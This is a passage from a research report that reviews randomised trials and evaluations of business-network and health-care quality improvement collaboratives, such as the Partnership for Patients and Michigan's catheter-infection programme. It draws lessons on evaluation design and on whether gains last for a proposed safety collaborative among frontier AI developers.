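Average attendance was 87%, which is high for people running young companies. This may be partly because the government department promised a certificate to managers who attended at least 10 of the 12 meetings and answered the surveys. Companies without meetings could earn the same certificate by answering the surveys, so the certificate cannot explain the later differences between the two groups.

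By the time the meetings ended, they had raised participants' sales by 8.1% compared with the other companies, and a year later the effect was 10.3%. A score for management practices also rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical spread between companies, and Cai and Szeidl found that the gains persisted. They estimated that the average firm's extra profit was twice the cost of organising and attending the meetings. Managers could have arranged such meetings themselves, but someone has to do the organising for everyone else's benefit, and strangers may not trust one another at first. A convenor can help with both problems.

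Some of the growth came from trade. Managers formed supplier, client or joint-investment partnerships with 1.2 more members of their own group than of a group they had met only once. A safety collaborative would not usually bring its members new customers, so the modest rise in the management score is a better guide to what it could achieve than the rise in sales.

Cai and Szeidl ran a separate experiment inside the groups to test how competition affects learning. They told some randomly chosen managers about a government grant for companies, which could help a competitor's business, and some about a savings product for managers themselves, which would not. For both products, managers who had not been told directly were about 30 percentage points more likely to apply if others in their group had been.

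In groups where members had more competitors, news about the grant spread less, but news about the savings product spread just as well. Cai and Szeidl point to a similar result from Ghana, where a new weaving technique spread less when researchers increased competition.

This supports Lyon and Maxwell's condition that programmes can spread a technique as long as the information isn't competitively sensitive. For AI developers, it suggests sorting practices by competitive sensitivity before deciding how to teach them. A company gives away little by explaining how it handles flaw reports from outsiders, but explaining how it found a weakness in its newest model could reveal how it trained the model. Peer meetings would probably work better for the handling of flaw reports. A coach who keeps each company's secrets might be able to help with the more sensitive practices, although none of these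 trials tested that.

### One adviser for several firms

Coaching is expensive if every organisation needs its own coach. Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie (2022), in *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting*, tested a cheaper version on Colombian car-parts companies. The details below come from a 2026 summary, *Group Consulting Produces Lasting Economic Gains for Auto Parts Firms in Colombia*, by Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that took part in the trial.

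All 159 firms received a diagnosis of their weaknesses and a plan for improvement. Some got nothing more and served as the comparison group. Others had 500 hours of individual consulting, at about $28,950 per firm. The rest had 408 hours in groups of three to eight firms from the same region, working on problems that several of their plans shared. This cost about $10,500 per firm.

A year after the programme, individual and group consulting had both raised the firms' use of good management practices by 8 to 9 percentage points. A convenor could therefore achieve the same change in almost three firms through group consulting for the price of one through individual consulting. After three to four years, the firms with group consulting also had significantly higher employment, sales and profits than the comparison firms. The gains from individual consulting were smaller and not statistically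 significant. The trial is good evidence that group consulting is better value, but with so few firms in each part of the trial, it is only weak evidence that group consulting also works better.

This need not contradict NIATx 200, in which individual coaching did better than group meetings, because the groups were very different. The American clinics listened to lectures or joined a monthly telephone conference, while a Colombian consultant spent hundreds of hours with a few firms, working on their known weaknesses. Individual coaching in NIATx 200 took perhaps 26 hours over 18 months. In the successful versions, an expert works on the organisation's own problems, and can apparently do this for several organisations at once if their problems are similar enough.

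### What was left years later

Researchers examined the records of 121 NIATx 200 clinics in Michigan, New York and Washington for the two years after the support ended. Among clinics with enough data, 41% sustained an improvement in waiting times, 28% in admissions and 27% in keeping patients. Only six of the 121 sustained all three.

These percentages are shares of all clinics with data, including some that may never have improved, so they do not show what share of the gain was kept. They may also overstate the programme's effect. About a quarter of clinics seemed to have made a lasting improvement in keeping patients, although no form of support had improved this on average. Some of these clinics had probably improved for reasons unrelated to the programme.

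Improvements made with coaching did not last any better than those made with other kinds of support. Of the 36 clinics that sustained at least two improvements, six had received only coaching and 12 only telephone conferences. The researchers found almost no significant differences in sustainment between the kinds of support, so coaching's lower number may be due to chance. Still, a convenor that chose coaching for its quick results would have no reason to expect it to make improvements last.

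The Colombian results are much more encouraging. According to IPA, firms that received group consulting were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely than comparison firms to still be in business after eight to ten years. Among surviving firms, group consulting raised employment by 28%, sales by 55% and profits by 48%. The estimates for individual consulting were about half as large and too imprecise to show whether it had any effect.

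Comparing only surviving firms can mislead because it ignores those that closed. Here, it probably understates the programme's effect. Group consulting improved survival most among firms that had been badly managed at the start, and keeping those firms in the sample would tend to lower the average for the group-consulting firms.

A more serious limit is that the researchers followed the firms through administrative records, which show what a firm sells but not how it is managed. A firm might have used the consultants' advice for three years, grown, and then dropped the practices while keeping its new customers. In case studies, firms said the groups had let them compare themselves with their peers and form long-term working relationships. Those relationships did not depend on the consultants, so they may partly explain why the gains lasted.

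The best evidence about the practices themselves comes from a trial in Indian textile plants. Consultants spent five months in some plants, finding problems and helping managers fix them, and one month in the control plants, where they only diagnosed problems. The trial covered only 17 firms, but Cai and Szeidl put the productivity gain at 17%. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned nine years after the experiment to see which practices the plants still used (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020).

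Nearly a decade later, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they still used significantly more of them than the control plants did. Bloom and colleagues describe the remaining gap as large.

The two most common explanations for dropping a practice were that a manager had left and that the firm's directors had too little time. Neither suggests that the practices had stopped being useful, though people may find it easier to blame a departed colleague than to say they never saw the point. If the explanations are right, the easiest way to protect a practice may be to teach more than one person to run it. AI developers would have particular reason to do this, because their senior safety staff are few and can easily find work elsewhere.

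Many practices had spread from the treated plants to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms. We can roughly check these results against the diffusion model with dropout. If plants dropped practices at a steady rate, losing half in nine years means a dropout rate of about 7.7% a year. There was almost no imitation between these firms, so the model predicts that the practices will eventually disappear from the industry unless someone teaches them again.

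The steady rate is only an assumption. Plants may have dropped the least useful practices in the first year or two and kept the rest for good, in which case the remaining gap could last much longer. Two measurements nine years apart can't show which happened, so a convenor would need to check every year or two to find out.

### Trials with only a few companies

Even with random assignment, results from volunteers may not apply to organisations that would not volunteer. The Nanchang companies and the English trusts had all asked to join, though the 14 trusts that dropped out show that some volunteers are reluctant too.

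Governments were involved in several of the trials. A federal institute paid for NIATx 200, and a city department recruited the companies in Nanchang. But researchers designed the trials, and none tested whether organisations behave differently when a government convenes the collaborative. None varied the threat of legislation, which some economists regard as the main reason companies join voluntary programmes.

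The trials also involved many more organisations than there are frontier developers. Suppose a convenor chose two out of five developers at random, helped them adopt a practice, and found that both then did better than all the others. There are ten ways to choose two developers out of five, so this result would occur by chance one time in ten even if the help had no effect. Researchers normally want that chance to be below one in twenty, and running the trial more carefully would not lower it. The other three developers would probably also be watching the two that were helped, and could copy the practice.

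A convenor could instead randomise teams inside each company. But practices spread easily within a firm, as they did among the Indian plants, so the comparison teams might soon be using them too.

Randomising practices looks more promising. A convenor might list ten safety practices of similar difficulty, choose five at random, and help every developer with those five. If the help had no effect, there would be only a 1 in 252 chance that developers would take up all five chosen practices more than any of the others. The main danger is that staff would neglect the other five to work on the chosen ones, which would make the help look more effective than it was.

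Such a trial would have to measure adoption of safety practices, because serious accidents are too rare to compare between groups. The English researchers recorded 19,254 operations and found only 26 deep infections with the bacterium they were trying to clear. Any group of AI developers is likely to have too few serious accidents for such a comparison.

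## Evaluations of health collaboratives while they ran

Randomised trials of collaboratives are scarce, so most of the evidence comes from evaluations of ordinary programmes. Some evaluations only compare hospitals with their own past, which is weaker evidence than also comparing them with hospitals that did not take part. Whether a programme looks successful can depend on which comparison is used, as it did for the largest government-run collaborative.

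### What the reviews found

Schouten, Hulscher and colleagues found 72 studies for *Evidence for the impact of quality improvement collaboratives* (2008), only nine of which had a controlled design. The evidence had grown by the time Wells, Tamir and colleagues wrote *Are quality improvement collaboratives effective?*, the review that Scrimshire and colleagues cite. That review started with 220 studies and kept 64 after excluding those with weaker designs. Ten of the 64 were randomised trials, 24 compared participants with outsiders before and after the programme, and 30 were interrupted time series, which use repeated measurements to see whether a trend changes once a programme begins.

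The review's figure of 83% counts a study as a success if at least one of its main measures improved, which is an easy test to pass with many measures. If a useless programme were judged on ten unrelated measures, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a false improvement, there would be a 22% chance of at least one doing so. NIHR Evidence's *Quality improvement collaboratives can improve clinical processes and patient outcomes*, a summary from Britain's public funder of health research, reports that the share falls to 73% when at least half of a study's main measures must improve significantly. Neither percentage measures the size of the improvements, and Wells and colleagues warn that fewer than a third of the studies met established standards for quality and reporting.

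The collaboratives that reported success mostly dealt with straightforward parts of care, where the evidence was strong and staff were clearly not following accepted guidelines. This fits IHI's rules for choosing a topic and Rogers's view that simple practices with obvious advantages spread fastest.

Only eight of the 64 studies tracked results for at least six months after the programme, and NIHR Evidence reports that all eight found lasting improvements. But evaluators have little reason to return to a programme that achieved nothing, so this is weaker evidence that improvements usually last than it seems.

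### Better care without better health

*The effectiveness of the quality improvement collaborative strategy* (Garcia-Elorrio, Rowe and colleagues, 2019) covers 29 studies of collaboratives in low- and middle-income countries, 24 of them from Africa. Collaboratives with no other support improved health workers' practices, such as testing patients or following a treatment protocol, by a median of 30 percentage points. Measures of patients' health expressed as percentages improved by a median of 0.3 points.

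The same review reports an effect on patients' health of 111.6 percentage points when collaboratives also included training. That figure rests on two projects in Niger, one of which had an estimated 222% reduction in newborn deaths. Deaths cannot fall by more than 100% from their starting level, but the reviewers measured effects against a projection of the trend before the programme. If deaths had been rising, the projected number could be far enough above the starting level to produce a reduction of more than 100%. The standard error was 227 points, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

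Garcia-Elorrio and colleagues rated 25 of the 29 studies as having a high or very high risk of bias. They graded the certainty of the evidence for each type of result as low or very low, except in a South African study of community health workers that combined a collaborative with training. In that study, the share of women who reported a visit from a health worker during pregnancy rose 55 percentage points more than in the comparison group, but clinic attendance after birth did not improve.

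Stroke care collaboratives in richer countries show much the same pattern. Lowther, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of quality improvement collaboratives in improving stroke care*, reviewed 12 collaboratives. All ten that measured care processes found some improvement, such as faster treatment or better screening. Of the six that measured patients' health, only two found an improvement, and both randomised trials among the six found no effect.

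This gap has several possible explanations. A collaborative may be too short for better care to show up in patients' health, as Lowther and colleagues suggest, or an evaluation may include too few patients to detect a modest benefit. Staff may also adopt the parts of a practice that are easiest to count, as some English trusts did when they screened patients for anaemia without treating it. A convenor can therefore expect a collaborative to change what organisations do, but needs separate evidence that the practice improves safety.

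### America's Partnership for Patients

The US government launched the Partnership for Patients in April 2011 with up to $1 billion in federal funding, according to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, 2011). CMS, which runs public health insurance for older Americans, also ran the programme. By the end of 2013, hospitals were supposed to cut preventable harm, such as infections and falls, by 40% from its 2010 level, and readmissions by 20%. The deadline later moved to the end of 2014. The government forecast that the programme would help save 60,000 lives over three years and could save up to $35 billion, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *Improving Patient Safety*.

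Government researchers estimated that 44% of harm in hospitals was preventable. In practice, hospitals would therefore meet the target of a 40% cut in preventable harm if total harm fell by only 17.6% (40% of 44%).

CMS could not coach thousands of hospitals itself, so it hired 26 organisations that already worked with them, known as Hospital Engagement Networks. They included state hospital associations and large hospital chains. The biggest network, run by the American Hospital Association and its research arm, had more than 1,700 hospitals. In all, over 3,700 hospitals joined a network, or about 72% of the country's general acute hospitals, according to *Project Evaluation Activity in Support of Partnership for Patients* (Fornango, Tignini and colleagues, 2015), an evaluation that CMS commissioned.

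The networks recruited hospitals, taught them practices that had worked elsewhere and gave them feedback on their results. CMS arranged national online events at which hospitals and networks taught one another. It also sent the networks monthly reports on their progress and called each one to discuss its results. Much of this followed the Breakthrough Series, but it lacked one basic feature of the Series, a common way for participants to measure themselves. To encourage hospitals to join, CMS had let them and their networks choose their own measures, starting points and reporting periods.

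National estimates from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a federal research agency, show that harms fell from 145 per 1,000 hospital stays in 2010 to 121 in 2013, a drop of 16.8%. By 2014 the drop was 17.0%, very close to the target. CMS's *Partnership for Patients* reports 2.1 million fewer harms, 87,000 lives saved and nearly $20 billion in savings between 2010 and 2014. Readmissions improved much less. They fell by 5.6% among patients in Medicare's traditional insurance plan, and the data for other patients, which ended in 2013, showed no fall.

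Estimates of this kind count the whole difference between each year and 2010, whatever caused it, including any background trend and improvements at hospitals that never joined a network.

### A dispute about the results

In August 2014, two American doctors who study the quality of care disputed the programme's claims in a medical journal article, *Did Hospital Engagement Networks Actually Improve Care?* Pronovost and Jha argued that the programme's weak design and lack of transparency made it hard to tell whether it had worked. Peter Pronovost was not opposed to the general idea, having led a well-known programme against infections in Michigan's intensive-care units. Fierce Healthcare's *Experts refute results of CMS patient safety program* summarises the complaints: each network had defined its own measures, CMS had done little to check the quality of the data, nobody independent had evaluated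 or reviewed the work, and clinicians had spent thousands of hours on a programme that taught researchers little about how to improve care.

CMS officials Conway, Wagner and colleagues (2014) replied that November in a letter with the same title as the article. They pointed out that the programme did have an independent evaluation and that its first report was already public. They were right. CMS's *Interim Assessment Report Appendices* (2014) has a submission date six weeks before the criticism appeared, and it describes a comparison with hospitals outside the networks. But the later evaluation by Fornango and colleagues supported the complaint about measures, concluding that the freedom to choose measures and starting points had made the networks' own data less useful.

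The evaluators therefore relied partly on other sources, such as insurance claims and reviews of medical records. They used these to compare hospitals in the networks with the roughly 28% that had not joined, giving more weight to non-participants that resembled the participants. Harm generally fell in both groups, and the evaluators could not detect a difference in how much it fell.

Some of the detailed results were more favourable. The evaluators estimated a 60% to 80% chance that the networks had substantially reduced pressure ulcers, and thought smaller reductions in blood clots and bloodstream infections were about as likely. But the range of plausible effects included zero in every case. They found no evidence of a large effect, defined as 20% or more, on an overall measure of harm. The programme's target was lower than that, at 17.6%, so this result does not rule out an effect big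 enough to matter.

National trends provided little more evidence that the networks made a difference. If they had, harm should have started to fall faster in early 2012, when they began work. Readmissions did start to fall faster, but none of the types of harm that the evaluators could test did.

The clearest example of a background trend is the fall in births that doctors induce early for no medical reason. The evaluation reports 118,000 fewer of these between 2011 and 2013, but they had been falling steadily since 2009, and the programme made them a separate priority only in March 2012. The decline levelled off that year. The campaign may have helped a little, but a before-and-after comparison would overstate its effect by including a good deal of progress made before the programme took up the subject.

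Fornango and colleagues offer two explanations for the similar results in the two groups. The programme may have helped both, because hospitals outside the networks could attend many of its events and may have copied their competitors. They mention an American organ-donation programme whose benefits seem to have spread this way. Or hospitals in the networks may have received more advice and acted on it without achieving any more than the others.

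Spillover cannot explain improvement that began before the programme, so at least part of the official total must come from the background trend. The evaluation cannot separate the two explanations for the rest. Many hospitals said in surveys that they had made changes because of the programme, and rated it the strongest influence. That is some evidence that the programme had an effect, but managers may not know what they would have done without it. The evaluators estimated that the national fall in harm had saved at least $8.67 billion, but could not say how much of this was due to the programme.

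### Renewed twice

The first networks finished in December 2014. i360Gov's *CMS Innovation Center reviving Partnership for Patients*, which relays a report in the trade magazine *Modern Healthcare*, describes plans to restart the programme and fix the flaw that had obscured its results. Seventeen networks won new contracts in September 2015, after a break of about nine months. Annual national figures are too coarse to show whether hospitals kept up their gains without help during the break.

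At the end of the second round, the American Hospital Association's network published its own results. AHA/HRET's *Partnership for Patients (PfP) Hospital Engagement Network (HEN) 2.0 Final Report* (2016) claims that the network's 1,500 or more hospitals prevented over 34,000 harms. It reports reductions of 40% in harm and 20% in readmissions, matching the programme's targets. A contractor has an interest in reporting that it met its targets, so its account carries less weight than a comparison with outside hospitals.

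In 2016 CMS merged the networks into an older quality programme and renamed them Hospital Improvement Innovation Networks. Sixteen of these worked with more than 4,000 hospitals, which left even fewer hospitals for comparison. Their targets were a 20% cut in all harm and a 12% cut in readmissions. CMS reports that harm fell by 13% between 2014 and 2017, and links this to 20,500 fewer deaths.

The new target was 97 harms per 1,000 hospital stays, a 20% cut from the 2014 rate of 121. AHRQ later revised its figures and put the 2014 rate at 99, which would mean hospitals had almost reached the target before they started. The percentages are therefore a better guide than the rates, and by 2017 hospitals were about two thirds of the way to the 20% cut.

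These contracts ended in March 2020, a little over eight years after CMS hired the first networks. The latest evaluation CMS lists is the second interim report, from 2015, and there seems to be no comparable independent evaluation of the later rounds. A convenor that keeps renewing a programme, even if it has good reasons, puts off finding out whether the participants still need it.

### Three programmes with comparison groups

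The Partnership for Patients was unusually hard to evaluate because it tried to reach every hospital in the country. Smaller programmes leave more non-participants to compare with the participants.

The US Bureau of Primary Health Care ran the Health Disparities Collaboratives for community health centres. *Improving the Management of Chronic Disease at Community Health Centers* (Landon, Hicks and colleagues, 2007) compared care for asthma, diabetes and high blood pressure at 44 participating centres and 20 others. Care for asthma and diabetes improved more at the participating centres. For example, staff there examined the feet of people with diabetes 21% more often, relative to the change at the other centres. Care for high blood pressure did not improve more than at the other centres, and neither did any of the health results the researchers checked, such as blood sugar levels or hospital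 visits for asthma.

This is fairly good evidence that a government convenor can change everyday practice. The researchers also compared each participating centre's care for the condition it was working on in the collaborative with its care for one it was not. A general improvement in how the centre was run should have helped both.

Britain's Safer Patients Initiative did less well. The Health Foundation, a charity, paid for it, and IHI helped run it. *Multiple component patient safety intervention in English hospitals* (Benning, Dixon-Woods and colleagues, 2011) compared nine hospitals in the initiative's second phase with nine similar hospitals outside it. Many aspects of care were already good or getting better in both groups, and the researchers could detect little additional benefit from the initiative. The NHS was running other safety campaigns at the time, some with similar features,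 so the comparison hospitals were also working to improve safety. Benning and colleagues acknowledged that they might have reached a different conclusion without a comparison group.

The third programme, Safe Care, Saving Lives, tried to reduce newborn deaths in the Indian states of Telangana and Andhra Pradesh. An international non-governmental organisation ran it in hospitals that belonged to government insurance schemes. *Effect of collaborative quality improvement on stillbirths, neonatal mortality and newborn care* (Zamboni, Singh and colleagues, 2021) compared 29 hospitals that took part from April 2017 with 31 that were due to join later but never did.

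The evaluators found no evidence that the programme reduced deaths or that staff followed the recommended practices more often. But most of the 29 hospitals hardly took part. Only nine were still active after 12 months and seven after 16, partly because the programme lost its permission to work in Andhra Pradesh.

The programme recommended 20 practices, and the nine hospitals that stayed for a year worked on an average of five. Eight of them worked on hand hygiene in the newborn unit, but none took up the guidance on giving antibiotics to women at risk of serious infection. The hospitals also rarely met. The organisers set up only one small group for shared learning, and its members chose to discuss how to refer newborns between hospitals. The evaluation therefore provides more evidence about how hard it is to start a collaborative than about what a working one can achieve.

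### Why before-and-after studies look better

The Indian figures show how much a comparison group can matter. These are the average rates of death within 28 days for babies admitted to newborn units:

| Deaths per 100 babies admitted | 2016 | After the programme | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating hospitals | 7.6 | 1.4 | −6.2 |
| Comparison hospitals | 8.0 | 1.7 | −6.3 |

A before-and-after study of the participating hospitals would have reported that deaths fell by about four fifths. A controlled study instead subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among participants:

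effect = (after − before) for participants − (after − before) for comparison hospitals

Here that gives −6.2 − (−6.3), or 0.1, so participants did very slightly worse than hospitals with no programme. The researchers' statistical estimate is more favourable, at three fewer deaths per 100 babies, but its margin of error runs from about 13 fewer deaths to seven more. With so few hospitals, the evaluation could have missed a real benefit, but it does show that most or all of the apparent success had other causes. Both states were investing heavily in care for mothers and newborns at the time. A fall this steep in about two years may also be partly due to survey errors, though these would probably have affected both groups.

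Subtracting the comparison group's change from the participants' change measures the programme's effect only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it. The result is too low if the programme's practices spread to the comparison group, and it can be too high if the participants volunteered and were already keener to improve.

Background trends aside, simple comparisons also make a programme look better than it is because organisations often sign up after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. Zamboni, Baker and colleagues (2020), in *How and under what circumstances do quality improvement collaboratives lead to better outcomes?*, give two more reasons. Most studies use self-reported data from participants, and many draw conclusions only from organisations that completed the programme. In India, a study of only those organisations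 would have covered seven hospitals and omitted the 22 that left.

The 32 studies in their review also suggest that collaboratives may work better with support from outside experts, committed leaders, effective teams and a good fit with national priorities. The evidence for each is weak, partly because reports on collaboratives seldom explain how the changes came about.

A collaborative for frontier AI developers would have even fewer outsiders to compare with its members than the Partnership for Patients did, because its convenor would probably want every company to join. If they all did, the convenor would have to compare practices instead of companies. It would also need to start measuring well before the launch, using the same definitions for every company. AHRQ's overall measure of harm had only one year of data from before the Partnership for Patients, too little to establish what hospitals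 had already been achieving without it.

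## What happened after health collaboratives ended

Researchers seldom study a collaborative after its support ends. In most of the follow-ups, participants kept much of their improvement for at least several months, although non-participants sometimes caught up. Some of the best-known successes never completely lost their support, so they are weaker evidence that gains last than they appear.

### A Swedish programme for heart attacks

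The most careful test took place in Sweden, where hospitals joined a collaborative to bring their heart attack treatment into line with national guidelines. *Quality Improvement in Coronary Care* (Carlhed, Bellman and colleagues, 2012) compared 19 participating hospitals with 19 others that did not know about the comparison. The organisers had invited all 73 hospitals in the national heart care registry. Only 21 accepted, and one of them never took part and another closed. The researchers matched the comparison hospitals to the participants by past performance and by whether they could carry out coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, on site.

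Teams followed the Breakthrough Series for six months and learned to get up-to-date results for their own hospital from the registry. The researchers then measured the use of five recommended treatments for 12 months. They withdrew all support, waited three months, and measured the use of the same treatments for another six months. The table shows the share of suitable patients who received each treatment in the two periods.

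| Treatment | Participants | Comparison hospitals | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopidogrel (prevents clots) | 73.7% → 79.0% | 54.3% → 67.2% | 19.4 → 11.8 |
| Coronary angiography | 72.3% → 70.7% | 55.3% → 63.7% | 17.0 → 7.0 |
| ACE inhibitors (lower blood pressure) | 71.1% → 64.1% | 59.3% → 57.7% | 11.8 → 6.4 |
| Heparin (prevents clots) | 83.7% → 88.1% | 72.1% → 84.4% | 11.6 → 3.7 |
| Cholesterol-lowering drugs | 91.3% → 93.0% | 83.5% → 88.6% | 7.8 → 4.4 |

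Participants maintained their use of four of the five treatments. Use of angiography, one of the four, fell by less than two points, which could easily be chance, but use of ACE inhibitors fell by seven points.

Averaged over the five treatments, the participants' lead over the comparison hospitals halved, from 13.5 points to 6.6. The participants' average rate rose by 0.6 points, while the comparison hospitals' rose by 7.4. The programme therefore looks very good when judged by the share of their gain that participants kept, but much less so when judged by their remaining lead.

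Only the clopidogrel gap was still statistically significant at the second measurement, but a real difference of a few points is hard to detect with 19 hospitals in each group. Participants were still ahead on all five treatments, so their lead had probably shrunk without disappearing.

Carlhed and colleagues offer two explanations for the catch-up. One is that results for individual hospitals became public for the first time between the two measurements, and the Swedish media began to debate why some hospitals treated heart attacks better than others. The other is that the work of the participants, who made up about a quarter of the Swedish hospitals that treat heart attacks, may have made the rest pay more attention to the subject.

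Publishing results might be a cheap alternative to running a collaborative if publication caused the catch-up. If spillover caused it, the collaborative was partly responsible.

Publication should have put pressure on participants too, yet they improved much less than the comparison hospitals. But participants had less room to improve, and the hospitals with the worst results had the most reason to be embarrassed. Neither explanation accounts for the comparison hospitals' slightly lower use of ACE inhibitors at the second measurement. To separate the two effects, a convenor could publish results for some practices and withhold the others for a year.

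The follow-up ended only about nine months after the support did. Carlhed and colleagues wanted a longer one, but other national campaigns on heart attacks started soon afterwards and would have made it impossible to separate the effects. A field with a tipping point can look stable for longer than nine months while it is slowly failing, so the study is good evidence against a quick collapse but weak evidence about anything later.

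The researchers also checked five parts of care that the programme had not targeted, such as ultrasound scans of the heart and the delay before patients received clot-dissolving drugs. None improved significantly more at participating hospitals, even when the gains in the targeted treatments were largest. Carlhed and colleagues contrast this with an American programme to prevent falls, where 29 of 34 teams said a year later that they had begun improvement work on new topics. That survey did not show whether the new work achieved anything. A convenor should probably assume that participants will improve the practices it targets and little else.

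### Late gains and patchy ones

A Dutch diabetes collaborative ran for one year, in 2005, and charged each site €23,750 to take part. A site consisted of a hospital clinic and a few general practices that shared patients. *Short- and long-term effects of a quality improvement collaborative on diabetes management* (Schouten, Hulscher and colleagues, 2010) compared six of these sites with nine others when the programme ended and again a year later.

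When the collaborative ended, patients' health was much the same in both groups. A year later, average systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) had fallen by 4.0 points from its starting level at participating sites and by 1.6 points at the others. A protective form of cholesterol had also risen slightly more at participating sites. The researchers had designed the study to detect a difference in average blood sugar, but it was identical in the two groups.

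The delay fits Lowther and colleagues' suggestion that better care takes time to improve patients' health. Among 32 measures, one or two would probably have differed significantly by chance. Several did, including the share of patients whom staff had advised to examine their own feet, so chance is unlikely to explain all the differences.

The Dutch figures also show why an evaluator needs to know where each group started. Participating sites checked the long-term blood sugar of 82% of patients in the year before the programme and 94% two years later, while the other sites went from 92% to 93%. The final gap was less than one point, but participants gained 11 points and the others only two. Some of that difference may be a ceiling effect, since a site that already checks 92% of its patients cannot improve by much.

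Two later Swedish collaboratives had even less consistent results. Both came out of a government-funded effort to make hospitals and clinics use their patient registries more. In one, five hospital teams worked on heart failure for a year, with eight days of meetings, at a cost of about $166,000. In the other, seven primary-care teams worked on osteoarthritis for six months, with two days of meetings, at a cost of about $32,000.

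*In-depth comparison of two quality improvement collaboratives from different healthcare areas* (Algurén, Nordin and colleagues, 2019) followed the 12 teams from 2013, when the programmes started, to 2016. The heart-failure teams made about five changes each to their work, compared with two for the other teams. Yet the study found no clear difference in how many results improved, although one programme had cost five times as much as the other.

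Part of the problem was the choice of targets. Some teams had already met theirs before the programme began. The heart-failure teams were supposed to get 90% of patients into organised exercise. None got beyond 26%, although all five improved in the first year and two were still improving in 2016. The osteoarthritis teams were supposed to lower the average age of patients on the register by finding the disease earlier, but the average age also depends partly on who lives in the area.

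Improvements tended to last longer in teams that had rewritten guidelines or agreed on a common programme of care. The diffusion model would predict this if such changes lower the dropout rate, but this is weak evidence because there were only 12 teams and no comparison group.

Most of the 12 teams had trouble getting their own results out of the registries and looked at them only at the start, or at the start and the end. Hospitals in the earlier heart-attack programme had learned to get and use their results in real time. Users of the heart-attack registry and its sister registries consulted their data about 14 times a year, compared with twice a year for users of the heart-failure registry. Algurén and colleagues speculate that this difference reflects the earlier programme's training, more than a decade later.

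### Maryland kept going and Bihar slipped back

A collaborative can officially end while its members are still adopting the practices. In Maryland, 31 maternity hospitals took part in a collaborative from June 2016 to December 2018 to reduce the number of first caesareans. They agreed to adopt practices from a list of 23. In *Residual influences of quality improvement collaboratives on practice change*, Callaghan-Koru, Wahid and colleagues (2022) surveyed the hospitals as the programme was ending and again 16 months later, and 27 answered both times.

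Twenty-four of those 27 hospitals said they had kept working through the list after the programme closed. The median number of practices in use rose from 12 to 17, and the median hospital had dropped only one practice. By the first measure of durability, these hospitals kept more than 100% of their gain.

This fits the finding from the English surgical trial that hospitals needed longer than planned to put a new practice in place. It also means an evaluation on the collaborative's last day could have underestimated its eventual effect. But the average doesn't show that three hospitals stopped working on the list and at least one dropped 12 practices.

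The practices that hospitals added late or dropped do not show a simple link between how much time or money a practice takes and whether it lasts. The most common late addition, adopted by 15 hospitals, was a protocol that encourages women to spend early labour at home. Fourteen hospitals added continuing training for staff in how to support women during labour, which takes time every year. The practice that hospitals dropped most often, in nine cases, was also a form of training, which taught staff how to turn a baby that is not lying head down.

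All of these figures come from a survey answered by the person who had led each hospital's work in the collaborative, and nobody checked the answers against what happened on the wards. There were also no comparison hospitals, so some of the late adoption may have been part of a wider trend.

In Bihar, a poor state in eastern India, participating hospitals lost much of their gain within months. The collaborative aimed to increase caesareans, because very few women in public hospitals could get one. IHI and the charity CARE India ran it as a Breakthrough Series with the state government until May 2019. *Quality improvement collaborative to increase access to caesarean sections* (Mehndiratta, Moharana and colleagues, 2025) compared eight participating hospitals with 22 others where caesareans had also been rare.

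| Share of births by caesarean | Before | During the programme | Nine months after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2.9% | 5.9% | 4.6% |
| Other hospitals | 2.6% | 3.3% | 3.4% |

In Bihar, participating hospitals kept 1.7 of the 3.0 points they had gained, or 57%. Their lead over the other hospitals fell from 2.6 points to 1.2, nearly all because the participants fell back. In Sweden, the gap had narrowed because non-participants improved.

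Staffing seems to explain much of the decline. Around the start of 2019, the state recruited extra doctors for operations and, according to Mehndiratta and colleagues, shared them equally between participating and non-participating hospitals. Caesareans then rose from 3.6% to 5.9% of births at participating hospitals but not at the others. The extra doctors apparently helped only where the collaborative had prepared hospitals to use them. But many of the staffing arrangements were temporary. One hospital relied on a single doctor for all its caesareans, and another paid for surgeons with a short-term grant. The gains shrank as these doctors left.

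The organisers had planned to hand the coaching over to the state government, with a training course for new coaches. This did not happen because of the pandemic, a shortage of money and a change in senior leadership. Several of the researchers worked for the organisations that ran the programme, which makes their report of a decline more convincing. The pandemic also ended the follow-up in February 2020, so they cannot say what happened later.

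A lasting change isn't always a good one. Data published by the World Health Organization suggest that caesarean rates above about 10% of births do not further improve mothers' survival. Two hospitals in the programme were already above 10% at the start, and the researchers left them out of the comparison. At one of them, the caesarean rate rose from 19.7% to 24.7% and kept rising after the support ended. The researchers did not record why women had the operation, so some of the increase may have been unnecessary surgery.

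### Michigan's ten years of low infection rates

The best-known evidence that a collaborative's results can last comes from intensive-care units in Michigan. Patients there often need a catheter, a tube that carries drugs into a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. Peter Pronovost, who later criticised the Partnership for Patients, led a programme that taught staff five practices: washing their hands, covering themselves and the patient with sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with disinfectant, avoiding veins in the groin where possible, and removing catheters that patients no longer needed.

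AHRQ paid for the first phase. *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (Pronovost, Goeschel and colleagues, 2010) reported infections per 1,000 catheter days. A catheter day is one patient having a catheter for one day.

| Time since the practices began | Mean rate | Median rate | Change after statistical adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 7.7 | 2.7 | |
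| 16 to 18 months | 1.3 | 0 | −62% |
| 34 to 36 months | 1.1 | 0 | −66% |

The raw average fell by 86% over three years, but a few units with extremely high rates had pulled up the starting average. The adjusted figure of 66% is a better estimate. Even that depends on an incomplete baseline, because only 55 of the 103 units supplied data from before they began, and most of the others had already started using the practices.

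Rates stayed low for a decade. By 2013 the yearly average was 0.76, down from 2.5 in 2004. These later figures cover 121 units and use a different baseline, so they do not match the earlier ones exactly, but they show no sign of a relapse.

Support for the units continued after federal funding for the first phase ended at about 18 months. The organisers told each unit to keep its team together, teach the practices to new staff, collect infection data every month and report the rates to key people in the hospital. Nearly all units said informally that they were doing this. They also kept meeting through the state's hospital association to work on other safety problems.

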